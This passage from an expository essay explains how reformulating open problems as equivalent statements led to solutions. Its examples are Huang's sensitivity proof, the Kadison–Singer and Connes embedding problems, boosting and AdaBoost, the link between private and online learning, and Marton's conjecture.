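- Γ(H) ≥ h(n) for every n and every H that does not contain exactly half the vertices;
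- s(f) ≥ h(deg f) for every Boolean function f.

Gotsman and Linial used Fourier analysis, but the idea can be explained briefly. Given H, define a function that is 1 on H and 0 elsewhere, then reverse its value at every string with an odd number of 1s. Of any two neighbouring strings, exactly one has its value reversed, so the new function changes along an edge exactly when the two ends are both in H or both outside it. Its sensitivity is therefore Γ(H). The coefficient of x₁x₂…xₙ in its polynomial is, up to sign, the size of H minus 2^(n−1), so the function has degree n unless H is exactly half the cube.

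The same construction also works in reverse, turning a function of degree n into a set H. If the function has a lower degree d, one can choose a term with d variables and set all the other variables to 0. This leaves a function of degree d on d bits, whose sensitivity is no larger than that of the original function.

This equivalence is lossless, so the 1988 results applied directly to Boolean functions. The logarithmic bound showed only that the degree is at most about 4ˢ, which is exponential in s. The √n construction was more informative because it ruled out any general bound better than s(f) ≥ √deg(f). Gotsman and Linial conjectured that this bound holds.

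### A matrix with signs

The conjecture remained open for 27 years, until Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved in five steps that any 2^(n−1) + 1 vertices of the hypercube include one with at least √n neighbours among them.

1. Start with the 2 × 2 matrix A₁ that has 0s on the diagonal and 1s off it. Build Aₙ from four blocks, with Aₙ₋₁ at the top left, −Aₙ₋₁ at the bottom right and identity matrices in the other two corners. Without the minus signs, Aₙ would be the hypercube's adjacency matrix.
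2. Show by induction that Aₙ² = nI. Squaring gives Aₙ₋₁² + I in the diagonal blocks, which is (n − 1)I + I = nI, and Aₙ₋₁ − Aₙ₋₁ = 0 in the other two.
3. Every eigenvalue of Aₙ is therefore √n or −√n. The diagonal entries are all 0, so the eigenvalues sum to 0, and each of the two values occurs 2^(n−1) times.
4. Delete the rows and columns of the vertices outside the chosen set. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, deleting k rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least the (k + 1)th largest of the original. Here k + 1 = 2^(n−1), so the remaining matrix has an eigenvalue λ ≥ √n.
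5. Take an eigenvector for λ and the vertex where its entry is largest in absolute value. Multiplying that entry by λ gives a sum of the entries at neighbouring chosen vertices, some with a minus sign. None of them is larger in absolute value, so there must be at least λ of them.

Step 2 depends on the signs. Each entry of Aₙ² is the signed sum of the two-step walks between two vertices. Every vertex has n such walks out and back. Two vertices that differ in two bits are joined by exactly two walks, which have opposite signs and cancel.

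The four-dimensional cube has 16 vertices, and A₄ has the eigenvalues 2 and −2, eight times each. The eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 2 form an eight-dimensional space. For any nine vertices, the vectors that are zero outside those vertices form a nine-dimensional space. Since 8 + 9 is more than 16, the two spaces share a non-zero vector. At the vertex where this vector's entry is largest in absolute value, the signed sum of the neighbouring entries is twice that entry. No neighbouring entry is larger in absolute value, so at least two of them are non-zero, and the vertex has at least two neighbours among the nine.

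The example function f shows that two is the best possible bound. It splits the cube into sets of seven and nine vertices. The larger set consists of 0000, which has no neighbours in the set, and eight vertices that form a cycle, so each of those eight has exactly two.

The ordinary adjacency matrix would not have helped. In four dimensions its eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, with multiplicities 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The eighth largest is 0, so interlacing gives no information about the nine vertices.

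Translated back, the theorem gives s(f) ≥ √deg(f). Avishay Tal had already proved that bs(f) ≤ deg(f)², and together the two inequalities give bs(f) ≤ s(f)⁴. A function of sensitivity 20 therefore has block sensitivity at most 160,000.

This fourth power may be too large. In *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)*, Ambainis and Sun (2011) found functions whose block sensitivity is ⅔s² − ⅓s, and no larger separation was known when Huang wrote. *On Separation between the Degree of a Boolean Function and the Block Sensitivity* (2021) improved the upper bound by a constant factor, to about 0.86s⁴, and *Sensitivity and Query Complexity under Uncertainty* (2025) still gives the fourth-power bound. Some of the gap between the upper and lower bounds may come from using degree as an intermediate step. Huang suggested that applying the spectral method directly to Boolean functions might close it.

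The result also depends on the function being total, meaning defined at every input. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that it fails for some partial functions. The paper also describes a by-product, a measure called spectral sensitivity, which is never larger than sensitivity and is polynomially related to the older measures for total functions.

The equivalence let Huang prove the main theorem without mentioning functions or computation, but it did not supply the matrix he used. That matrix turned out to be close to something algebraists knew well. *The sensitivity conjecture, induced subgraphs of cubes, and Clifford algebras* (Mathews, 2019) recast the proof in terms of Clifford algebras. Such an algebra can contain n elements that each square to 1, where swapping two different elements in a product changes its sign. When the sum of these elements is squared,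 the cross terms cancel and the result is n. Every ingredient of the proof was available in 1992, but it took 27 years for somebody to put the signs on the hypercube's edges.

### From quantum states to lists of vectors

The Kadison–Singer problem took much longer to reach the people who solved it. In 1959, Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked whether complete information about one part of a quantum system determines the state of the whole. Quantum theory represents measurable quantities by operators, which in this problem are matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. Diagonal matrices commute with each other, so in principle a physicist can measure the quantities they represent together. A state assigns an expected value to every quantity, and a pure state is one that is not a mixture of other states. The precise question was whether every pure state on the diagonal matrices extends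 to only one pure state on all bounded matrices. The physicist Paul Dirac had written as though it did, but Kadison and Singer leaned towards the opposite view.

In 1979 Joel Anderson showed that the problem is equivalent to a question about breaking up finite matrices. To pave a square matrix T with zeros on its diagonal is to sort its indices into r groups so that the block of T formed by each group's rows and columns has norm at most ε times the norm of T. The norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If T is the adjacency matrix of a graph whose edges all run between two sides, taking the sides as the groups makes both blocks zero. Anderson's paving conjecture was that for every ε > 0 some number r of groups is enough for all such matrices of any size.

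In *Consequences of the Marcus/Spielman/Srivastava solution of the Kadison-Singer Problem*, Casazza and Tremain (2014) call this perhaps the most significant advance on the problem, because it opened a specialized question about C*-algebras to everyone in analysis. C*-algebras generalize algebras of matrices. Jean Bourgain and Lior Tzafriri proved in 1991 that matrices with small entries can be paved. That year, Charles Akemann and Anderson showed that paving certain projections, which are matrices that project space onto a subspace, would be enough. By 2006 Casazza, Tremain and others had connected the problem to major open questions in about a dozen fields, including signal processing, and solving any of them would have solved the rest.

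*The Kadison-Singer problem in discrepancy theory* (Weaver, 2004) gave one of these versions. Discrepancy theory studies how evenly one can divide a collection into groups. Suppose u₁, …, uₘ are vectors of squared length at most δ whose squared components in every direction add up to exactly 1. Weaver asked for a division into groups such that the squared components within each group add up to at most 1 − θ in every direction, where δ and θ are positive constants that work in every dimension. The Kadison–Singer problem has a positive answer exactly when such constants exist for some fixed number of groups. This version is linked to paving because the columns of a projection matrix can serve as the vectors, so sorting the vectors into groups is the same as sorting the indices.

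The limit on length is necessary because a vector of length 1 gives whichever group receives it a total of 1 in that vector's direction.

Quanta Magazine's *‘Outsiders’ Crack 50-Year-Old Math Problem* (2015) reports that the new version drew almost no response. In 2008 the computer scientist Daniel Spielman described work on sparsifying networks, or removing most of a network's connections while keeping its important properties, and the mathematician Gil Kalai noticed a resemblance to the Kadison–Singer problem. Spielman then found Weaver's version and saw a familiar question in it. If vectors represent the edges of a network, the problem is to colour the edges red and blue so that both colours have electrical properties similar to the original network's. A long vector corresponds to an edge that provides the only connection between two parts of the network. Spielman expected the proof to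 take a few weeks, but it took five years of work with Adam Marcus and Nikhil Srivastava.

### Averaging polynomials

In *Interlacing Families II*, Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (2013) proved the following theorem about random vectors. Let v₁, …, vₘ be independent random vectors with finitely many possible values. Suppose the expected sum of the matrices vᵢvᵢ* is the identity, and each vᵢ has expected squared length at most ε. Then with positive probability the largest eigenvalue of the actual sum is at most (1 + √ε)².

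The theorem can be applied to dividing the vectors uᵢ into two groups by placing a copy of √2 uᵢ at random in either the first or second half of the coordinates of a space with twice the dimension. Then ε = 2δ, and the theorem guarantees that some division gives both groups a total of at most ½(1 + √(2δ))² in every direction. A perfect division would give ½. With δ = 1/18, the bound is 8/9, which is below 1 in every dimension and so settles the Kadison–Singer problem.

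Standard inequalities for random matrices give a bound that holds with high probability but grows with the logarithm of the dimension, so they cannot provide constants that work in every dimension. Marcus and colleagues instead sought a bound that holds with nonzero probability, even if that probability is tiny.

Their proof averages the characteristic polynomial of the random sum, whose roots are the sum's eigenvalues, over all outcomes. Averaging polynomials usually destroys information about their roots. For example, the average of (x − 1)(x − 2) and (x − 5)(x − 6) is x² − 7x + 16, which has no real roots. But (x − 1)(x − 4) and (x − 2)(x − 6) have a common interlacing, because 3 lies between the two roots of each. Whenever polynomials have a common interlacing, at least one of them has a largest root no greater than that of their average. In this case the average's largest root is about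 4.85, and the largest root of (x − 1)(x − 4) is 4. Marcus and colleagues proved that if one fixes the random vectors one at a time, the polynomials for the possible choices at each stage have a common interlacing. Therefore, in at least one outcome, the largest eigenvalue is no greater than the largest root of the averaged polynomial.

The remaining step is to bound the largest root of the averaged polynomial. Let Aᵢ be the expected value of vᵢvᵢ*. The averaged polynomial comes from the determinant of y₁A₁ + … + yₘAₘ by subtracting the derivative with respect to yᵢ, for each i in turn, and then setting every yᵢ equal to x. The proof follows a point that stays above all the roots, meaning that the polynomial is positive there and at every point with larger coordinates. At the start, every coordinate of the point is √ε + ε. Each subtraction may move the roots, but raising the matching coordinate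 by 1 + √ε keeps the point above them. The proof uses a "barrier function", which grows as the point approaches the roots, to measure how close it is to them. At the end, every coordinate is √ε + ε + 1 + √ε = (1 + √ε)², so the largest root is at most (1 + √ε)².

Spielman and Srivastava already had a one-variable barrier argument from their work with Joshua Batson on sparsification. With Marcus, they had to extend it to many variables and develop the method of interlacing polynomials, which specialists in the problem had never seen. The result also proves Anderson's conjecture, with (6/ε)⁴ groups. By this bound, 20,736 groups are enough to halve the norm, while the best lower bound known in 2013, 1/ε², shows only that at least four are needed.

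Casazza and Tremain write that almost everyone expected a negative answer, and that the problem probably stayed open so long partly because people were looking only for a counterexample. Because Weaver's version concerns finite lists of vectors, Marcus and colleagues could test their own guess with millions of computer simulations. They found no counterexample and concluded that the answer was probably yes. Nobody could have run such a test with pure states on infinite matrices. Marcus told Quanta Magazine that the problem had two hard parts, and that earlier researchers had already removed the one that belonged to C*-algebras. This seems a fair division of the credit, since Marcus also admitted that he had had no idea what the problem said in its original language.

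Nima Anari and Shayan Oveis Gharan soon used ideas from the proof to show that a 1970 algorithm for a version of the travelling salesman problem gives far better approximations than anyone had proved.

The 2013 proof shows that a good division exists but gives no efficient way to find one. In September 2026 three teams independently found polynomial-time algorithms, all for Weaver's version. They measure a division's imbalance by the norm of the difference between the two groups' matrix sums. Ezeunala and Jiang (2026), in *Kadison-Singer in Deterministic Polynomial Time*, guarantee an imbalance of at most 13√δ, and Kathuria (2026), in *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy II*, guarantees at most 35√δ. The imbalance can never exceed 1, so even the 13√δ bound is informative only when δ is below 1/169. According to Vagnozzi (2026), in *Hardness of algorithmic Kadison-Singer problem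 from approximate hypergraph colouring*, the smallest constant in front of √δ for which a division always exists lies between 2 and 2.176. Vagnozzi also proves that for some constants c arbitrarily close to 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of vectors that can be divided perfectly from lists where every division has an imbalance of at least c√δ.

### Quantum games and the halting problem

The third problem, Connes's embedding problem, had a negative answer that came from the theory of computation. Alain Connes raised it in 1976. It concerns von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on a possibly infinite-dimensional space. Some of them have a trace, a function that behaves like the average of a matrix's diagonal entries. The problem asks whether finite matrices can approximate every von Neumann algebra that has a trace. This means that for any finite set of elements, any maximum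 product length and any desired accuracy, there are finite matrices whose products up to that length have the same traces as the corresponding products of the elements, to within that accuracy.

Eberhard Kirchberg showed in 1993 that the problem is equivalent to several others, one of which concerns two ways to combine a pair of algebras. The algebras can act on separate spaces, which a tensor product joins into a larger one, or they can act on one shared space so that every element of one algebra commutes with every element of the other. Kirchberg conjectured that for certain algebras built from free groups, both ways give the same norm.

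Physicists have the same two options when they describe measurements in two separated laboratories. They can give each laboratory its own space, or use one shared space on which the two laboratories' measurements commute. Boris Tsirelson asked whether the two descriptions allow the same outcome probabilities, once limits are included. *Connes' embedding problem and Tsirelson's problem* and *Tsirelson's problem and Kirchberg's conjecture*, which appeared on the same day in 2010, connected this question to Kirchberg's conjecture. A positive answer to Connes's problem would imply a positive answer to Tsirelson's. *Connes' embedding problem and Tsirelson's problem* proved the converse only from a stronger version of Tsirelson's statement, with matrices instead of numbers as coefficients.

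Computer scientists knew Tsirelson's question as one about games. A referee sends a question to each of two players, who share an entangled quantum system but cannot communicate, and a fixed rule determines from their answers whether they win. The value of the game is the highest winning probability they can reach or approach. This value depends on how the players' measurements are described, so every game has a tensor value and a commuting value, and the commuting value is at least as high. If Tsirelson's problem had a positive answer, the two values would always be equal.

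In *MIP\*=RE*, Ji and colleagues (2020) found a procedure that turns any Turing machine into a game. If the machine halts, its game has a tensor value of 1. If the machine runs forever, the value is at most ½. RE is the class of problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time, such as whether a machine halts. MIP\* is the class for which a referee can check a "yes" answer by questioning players who share entanglement.

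A positive answer to Tsirelson's problem would now make the halting problem solvable. One program can search through strategies of larger and larger finite dimension to get lower bounds that approach the tensor value. Another can solve a series of optimization problems called semidefinite programs to get upper bounds that approach the commuting value. If the two values were always equal, one could run both programs on the game of any Turing machine. Either the lower bound would eventually rise above ½, showing that the machine halts, or the upper bound would eventually fall below 1, showing that it runs for ever. Turing proved that no program can decide this for every machine, so some game must have a commuting value strictly above its tensor value. Tsirelson's problem therefore has a negative answer, and so does Connes's.

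*MIP\*=RE* also describes a particular game with this property. The machine behind it uses its own description to construct the game, like the self-reproducing programs that Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. It then computes upper bounds on the game's commuting value and halts if one falls below 1. If it halted, the game's tensor value would be 1, and its commuting value could not be below 1, which contradicts the bound. The machine therefore runs for ever, so the tensor value is at most ½. Since no upper bound falls below 1, the commuting value is exactly 1.

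Connes's formulation contains nothing about computation, so it is hard to see how anyone could have applied the halting problem to it directly in 1976. Kirchberg's work and the two 2010 papers turned it into a statement about games, where an argument based on the halting problem does apply. That argument still needed a difficult construction, which came from research on what a limited referee can verify by questioning powerful players.

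The chain of translations turned out to be unnecessary. *MIP\*=RE* mentions a later argument from elementary logic that derives the negative answer to Connes's problem without going through Tsirelson's problem or Kirchberg's conjecture. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) gives a related argument for Tsirelson's problem, in which a search through formal proofs replaces the semidefinite programs. Both arguments are shorter, but they still need the games, which are the hardest part of the proof.

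The result has since led to others, including *MIPco=coRE* (2025), which proved the matching theorem for commuting strategies. With these strategies, the referee can check exactly the problems for which a program can confirm every "no" answer in finite time. The two descriptions that Tsirelson thought might agree therefore differ computationally about as much as they could.

### How much of each equivalence the solution used

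None of the three solutions needed a full equivalence. Huang used only the implication from the hypercube statement to the one about Boolean functions. Marcus and colleagues proved a statement that was known to imply a positive answer to the Kadison–Singer problem, and did not use the converse. A positive answer to Connes's problem implies a positive answer to Tsirelson's, so a negative answer to Tsirelson's was enough to settle both.

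The converse guarantees that nobody will waste years trying to prove a translated statement that is false when the original is true. It also lets researchers turn counterexamples to the new statement into counterexamples to the original. The 1988 construction on the hypercube became a Boolean function whose sensitivity is only about the square root of its degree, and Gotsman and Linial based their conjecture on it. Anyone who hoped to settle the Kadison–Singer problem by finding a matrix that cannot be paved was also relying on the converse. But a theorist who only wants to solve a problem often needs just one implication, in the right direction, and that may be much easier to prove than an equivalence.

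These cases also give little evidence of how often a reformulation leads to a solution. The sensitivity conjecture had many known equivalents and the Kadison–Singer problem had about a dozen, and each was solved through one of them. The Riemann hypothesis has even more and is still unproved. Promising equivalents are difficult to pick in advance, though it probably helps if a new version is elementary to state, finite enough to test on a computer and close to something that another field is actively working on. Weaver's version of Kadison–Singer had all of these advantages but went almost unnoticed until Kalai happened to hear about Spielman's work on networks.

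## Equivalence proofs that contain a procedure, and what a loose bound costs

Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava proved in 2013 that good divisions exist, but efficient ways of finding them took another 13 years. In learning theory, one equivalence came with an algorithm from the start, because its proof was a method, called boosting, for turning one kind of learner into another. Boosting became widely used, mostly by people who have not read the theorem.

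### Weak and strong learners

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984. A concept class is a set of possible rules, such as all rules of the form "x is positive if it is at least t". The learner receives random inputs from an unknown distribution, labeled by an unknown rule from the class, and outputs a hypothesis. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution. The class is PAC learnable if some learner can reach any desired error above zero, with any desired confidence short of certainty, for every rule in the class and every distribution. An efficient learner must also run in polynomial time.

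A weak learner only has to do better than random guessing. *Theoretical Machine Learning* (Hazan and Eisenach, 2016) defines it as a learner whose error is at most ½ − γ for some fixed γ > 0, called its edge. With an edge of 0.1, a hypothesis is right at least 60% of the time.

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether every class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong one. Running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote doesn't settle this, since all the hypotheses might fail on the same inputs. They had a reason to expect a negative answer, because when inputs always come from the uniform distribution, there is a class that efficient algorithms can learn weakly but not strongly.

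Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the two notions are equivalent when the learner must cope with every distribution. The construction changes the distribution so that the weak learner has to find something new:

1. Run the weak learner on the original distribution to get a hypothesis h₁.
2. Filter new examples so that h₁ is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. On this mixture h₁ is no better than a coin toss. Run the weak learner on it to get h₂.
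3. Keep only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and run the weak learner on those to get h₃.
4. Output the majority vote of the three.

Suppose each hypothesis has error p on its own distribution. The vote fails when h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, or when they disagree and h₃ is wrong. If the first event has probability q, the filtering in step 2 makes the probability of disagreement 3p − 2p² − q/p. Since h₃ is wrong on a fraction p of the disagreements, the vote's error is q + p(3p − 2p² − q/p) = 3p² − 2p³. The q terms cancel, so the error doesn't depend on how often h₁ and h₂ are both wrong.

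The three-way vote reduces an error of 40% to 35.2%. It can then serve as the weak learner in a larger vote of the same kind, and further levels reduce the error to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%. Six levels combine 3⁶ = 729 weak hypotheses.

Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the clumsy recursion with a single vote and proved that no method can always use fewer hypotheses. But Freund's algorithm was awkward to use because the edge had to be known in advance.

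### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire removed that requirement in the mid-1990s with AdaBoost. It works on a fixed set of m labelled examples and gives each a weight, initially 1/m. Each round has three steps:

1. The weak learner produces a hypothesis for the weighted examples. Let r be the total weight of the examples that it gets wrong.
2. The hypothesis receives a voting strength a = ½ ln((1 − r)/r), which is larger when r is smaller.
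3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by eᵃ and of every other example by e⁻ᵃ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

After T rounds, the final classifier takes a vote of all T hypotheses, weighted by their voting strengths.

Suppose there are ten examples and the first hypothesis gets three wrong, so that r = 0.3 and a is about 0.42. The weight of each misclassified example rises from 0.1 to about 0.167, and the weight of each of the others falls to about 0.071. The three misclassified examples now have exactly half the total weight, as in the second step of Schapire's construction.

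The weights also give a bound on the training error, the fraction of the m examples that the final vote gets wrong. Without the rescaling, each round would multiply the total weight by 2√(r(1 − r)). An example that the final vote misclassifies has had at least as much voting strength against it as for it, so its unrescaled weight is still at least 1/m. The fraction of such examples therefore can't exceed the unrescaled total weight. If every hypothesis has an edge of at least γ, each round's factor is at most √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). After T rounds, the training error is at most

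exp(−2γ²T).

With an edge of γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the bound drops below 1/1,000 once the number of rounds T exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02 ≈ 345.4. The training error must be a multiple of 1/1,000, so it is zero after 346 rounds. With half the edge, the same argument guarantees zero training error only after 1,382 rounds.

Zero training error alone doesn't make the classifier accurate on new inputs. But the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of m, so with enough data the vote is simple compared with the number of examples it fits. Standard PAC bounds then guarantee low error on new inputs, which completes another proof that weak learners can be made strong.

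The guarantee depends on the weak learner keeping its edge on every reweighted sample. Real data often contain wrong labels, and AdaBoost can put more and more weight on those examples. Even so, AdaBoost grew out of a question about an equivalence and worked well enough to spread far beyond learning theory. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used it to build a face detector fast enough for live video, and later forms of boosting became a standard choice for tabular data.

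### Private learning and online learning

Another equivalence in learning theory connects two subjects that seemed to have little in common. Its proof also contains a procedure, but the procedure needs far too much data to run.

The first subject is learning from sensitive data. A simple way to learn a threshold is to put the cutoff at the smallest positive example, but this publishes somebody's data. Differential privacy rules it out by limiting how much any one example can affect the output. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

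Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, replacing one person's data can raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to at most about 11.1%, plus δ, which is normally tiny. Privacy is "pure" if δ = 0 and "approximate" otherwise. The equivalence concerns PAC learning with approximate privacy.

The second subject, online learning, has no probability distribution. Inputs arrive one at a time, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one. The Littlestone dimension d of a class of rules is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every sequence of labels along a path from the root to a leaf fits some rule in the class. Nick Littlestone proved in 1987 that the best online learner makes at most d mistakes if some rule in the class fits all the labels, and that an adversary can force that many. For thresholds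 on 2ᵈ ordered points, the adversary forces d mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring each prediction wrong. On an infinite ordered set, the number of mistakes has no limit.

Alon, Livni and colleagues proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) that a private learner for a class of Littlestone dimension d needs at least a constant times log* d examples. Here log* is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. For 65,536, taking base-two logarithms repeatedly gives 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* is 4.

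The proof starts with thresholds. A Ramsey-type theorem shows that, for any learner, there is a large set of points on which its behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the examples rather than their positions. Restricting to this set shrinks the domain enormously, which is why log* appears in the bound. On the set, the learner's probability of calling a point positive must jump noticeably at one of its examples. If that example moves, the jump moves with it, so the outputs contain information about the example's position. Privacy limits how many positions the outputs can distinguish, and with too few examples this limit contradicts the size of the set.

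Alon and colleagues extended the bound to other classes with a theorem from model theory, a branch of logic. The Littlestone dimension equals a rank that Saharon Shelah defined in the 1970s, and his work implies that any class of Littlestone dimension d contains a copy of the thresholds on about log d points. Taking one more logarithm hardly changes log*, so nearly the same lower bound applies to these classes. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the thresholds on an infinite set, therefore has no private learner, even though a constant number of examples is enough to learn thresholds to a given accuracy without privacy.

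### Global stability

Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) settled an open question in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* by proving that every class of finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner. Their proof uses a new property, which they called global stability. A learner is globally stable if there is one hypothesis that it outputs with probability at least η when it receives n fresh random examples. Global stability therefore concerns replacing all the examples, rather than changing one as in differential privacy.

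If a learner always outputs a hypothesis that fits its sample, any hypothesis it outputs often must also be fairly accurate. A hypothesis with error p fits n random examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the learner outputs it with probability at least η, then η ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ, so p is at most ln(1/η)/n. With η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.46%.

Bun and colleagues obtain a globally stable learner from an online learner that makes at most d mistakes. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

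1. Run the online learner on random samples. Some number of mistakes i, between 0 and d, must occur with probability at least 1/(d + 1).
2. If i = d, each run with d mistakes has ended at the true rule, because otherwise another example could force a further mistake. The true rule is then a frequent output.
3. If i = d − 1, draw two samples and compare the resulting hypotheses. If these agree often, some hypothesis is already frequent.
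4. If they usually disagree, take an input where they differ and guess its label by tossing a coin. Add this example to the sample whose hypothesis contradicts the guess. Half the time the guess is correct, and the online learner makes its last possible mistake and arrives at the true rule.
5. For smaller i, hold a knockout tournament between samples, with one guess for each match.

The tournament can require about 2ᵈ guesses, and the argument works only if all of them are correct. The probability of this is roughly 2^(−2ᵈ), so the guaranteed stability η is extremely small.

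The remaining conversion, from global stability to privacy, is simple. It runs the stable learner on about 1/η separate samples and collects the hypotheses in a list. Each person's example affects only one entry in the list, so a private counting algorithm can publish the entries that appear often. Another private algorithm then uses fresh data to pick an accurate hypothesis from these. The total number of examples is about n/η, which is doubly exponential in d. The first version of the paper claimed a single-exponential bound, but the argument contained an error.

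Bun and colleagues warned that the equivalence "should not be regarded as an efficient transformation", but it did have one consequence that resembles boosting. Suppose a class has a learner with a mediocre privacy guarantee, where δ is slightly below 1/n² for n examples. The lower bound of Alon and colleagues implies that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, so it also has a learner whose δ shrinks exponentially with n. AdaBoost builds its strong classifier by calling the weak learner, whereas this argument uses only the fact that the mediocre learner exists. Bun and colleagues left open whether anyone could improve the original learner directly.

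Global stability soon had uses outside privacy. In 2022 Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues defined a learner as replicable if two runs on independent samples, using the same internal random bits, usually give exactly the same output. Sharing the random bits helps the outputs match. Suppose two laboratories estimate the same quantity, get values 0.001 apart, and round to a grid with spacing 0.1. With a fixed grid, the two values could always fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the laboratories shift the grid by a shared random offset, this happens only 1% of the time.

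Zachary Chase, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff later compared replicability with global stability, which doesn't allow shared random bits. A replicable learner can be made to repeat its output with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but for many learning problems no globally stable learner can do that. In 2023 Mark Bun and others proved that, for a broad class of statistical problems, replicability and approximate differential privacy are equivalent in terms of the amount of data needed. The equivalence fails for running time, because some problems have fast private algorithms but no fast replicable ones unless public-key cryptography can be broken.

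### How much data privacy requires

*Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2020) then reduced the doubly exponential bound to about d⁶. The earlier procedure narrowed the class until only one hypothesis remained, and each step multiplied the data required. Ghazi and colleagues found a condition, irreducibility, under which an intermediate class is already stable enough to yield a private hypothesis, so the narrowing can stop early. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) refined this idea and lowered the bound to about d⁵.

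In October 2026, Moran and Yan proved a bound of order d log d in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*. They started from the exponential mechanism, a standard private algorithm that picks a hypothesis at random and strongly favours those that fit the data. The candidates normally have to be fixed in advance, because a candidate that appears only when one person's example is present would reveal that the example was in the data. Moran and Yan allow such candidates but make them unlikely to be picked.

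Moran and Yan's simplest case is learning a subspace, where the candidates are the subspaces spanned by vectors in the data. Removing a vector may eliminate a candidate, but the remaining data vectors in that candidate span a subspace one dimension smaller. Moran and Yan give smaller subspaces a bonus, which makes this smaller subspace much more probable than the eliminated candidate. For general classes, they use ideas from model theory to construct a rank that takes the place of dimension.

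At d = 65,536, and leaving out constants and minor factors, the bounds compare as follows:

| Result | Examples | At d = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Alon and colleagues | log* d | 4 |
| Upper bound, Bun and colleagues | 2^(2ᵈ) | 2^(2^65,536) |
| Upper bound, Ghazi and colleagues | d⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Upper bound, Lyu | d⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Upper bound, Moran and Yan | d log d | 1.0 × 10⁶ |

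The gap between 4 and a million reflects a real difference between classes, whereas most of the gap for grid minors came from weaknesses in the methods of proof. Private learners for thresholds come close to the log* d lower bound. Other classes can't be learned with fewer than d examples even without privacy, because their VC dimension is d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Several researchers therefore conjectured that the large bound was due only to VC dimension, and that a polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d would always be enough.

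Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) refuted this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, a month after Moran and Yan's result. They constructed classes of VC dimension 2 whose private learners need order d log d examples. They start from the class of lines in a plane, where a point is positive if it lies on the line. They then use many planes, each with its own line. A positive example on one plane also reveals how that line relates to the lines on certain earlier planes. The training data come from a secret sequence of d − 2 planes. If the sample is much smaller than d log d, each plane contributes too few examples for a private algorithm to make enough use of them.

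Moran and Yan's bound is therefore the best possible in terms of d alone, up to a constant. Knowing both the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension still wouldn't determine how much data a class needs. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) constructs pairs of classes that match in both dimensions but need different amounts of data. The amounts differ because a class can contain several independent hard problems, and neither dimension measures how the data needed for each adds up.

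The equivalence settles which classes have private learners, because any finite bound is enough for that. It is much less informative about how much data a private learner needs, and six years of better proofs have shown that Littlestone dimension is the wrong quantity for predicting that amount.

### Sets that are almost subspaces

Additive combinatorics studies how sets behave under addition. Researchers in the field already had exponential bounds for two problems and wanted polynomial ones, so an equivalence with exponential loss would have been useless.

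The first problem concerns sets of n-bit strings, where strings are added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. For a set A, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A is a subspace, meaning a non-empty set closed under addition, then A + A is no larger than A. The problem is to determine how close A must be to a subspace if A + A is at most K times as large as A.

The smallest subspace containing A can be far larger than A. Suppose A consists of 20 strings, each with a single 1 in a different position. Then A + A has 191 members, so K is 9.55, but the smallest subspace containing A has 2²⁰ members, more than a million. Katalin Marton suggested covering A with several shifted copies, or translates, of one subspace. Her conjecture, also called the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, is that for some constant C, at most 2K^C translates of a subspace no larger than A are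 always enough. In the example, 20 translates of the subspace containing only the zero string cover A. Imre Ruzsa proved a version with 2K² · 2^(K⁴) translates.

If a few translates of a small subspace cover A, then A + A can't be much larger than A. The conjecture would supply the converse, so the two ways of being almost a subspace would imply each other with only a polynomial loss in the bounds.

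The second problem concerns functions that are almost quadratic polynomials. Take a function f from n-bit strings to single bits. Choose strings x, h₁, h₂ and h₃ at random, and add up the values of f at the eight points reached from x by adding some, all or none of the h's. If f is a polynomial of degree at most 2, the total is always even. If f is random, the total is even about half the time. Subtract the probability of an odd total from the probability of an even one. The eighth root of this difference is the U³ norm of f, with its values written as ±1 instead of bits. The inverse theorem for the U³ norm states that if the norm is at least 1/K, then f agrees with some quadratic polynomial on noticeably more than half of all inputs. The known proofs gave an advantage over one half that was exponentially small in a power of K, and the conjecture was that the advantage is at least 1/K^C for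 some constant C.

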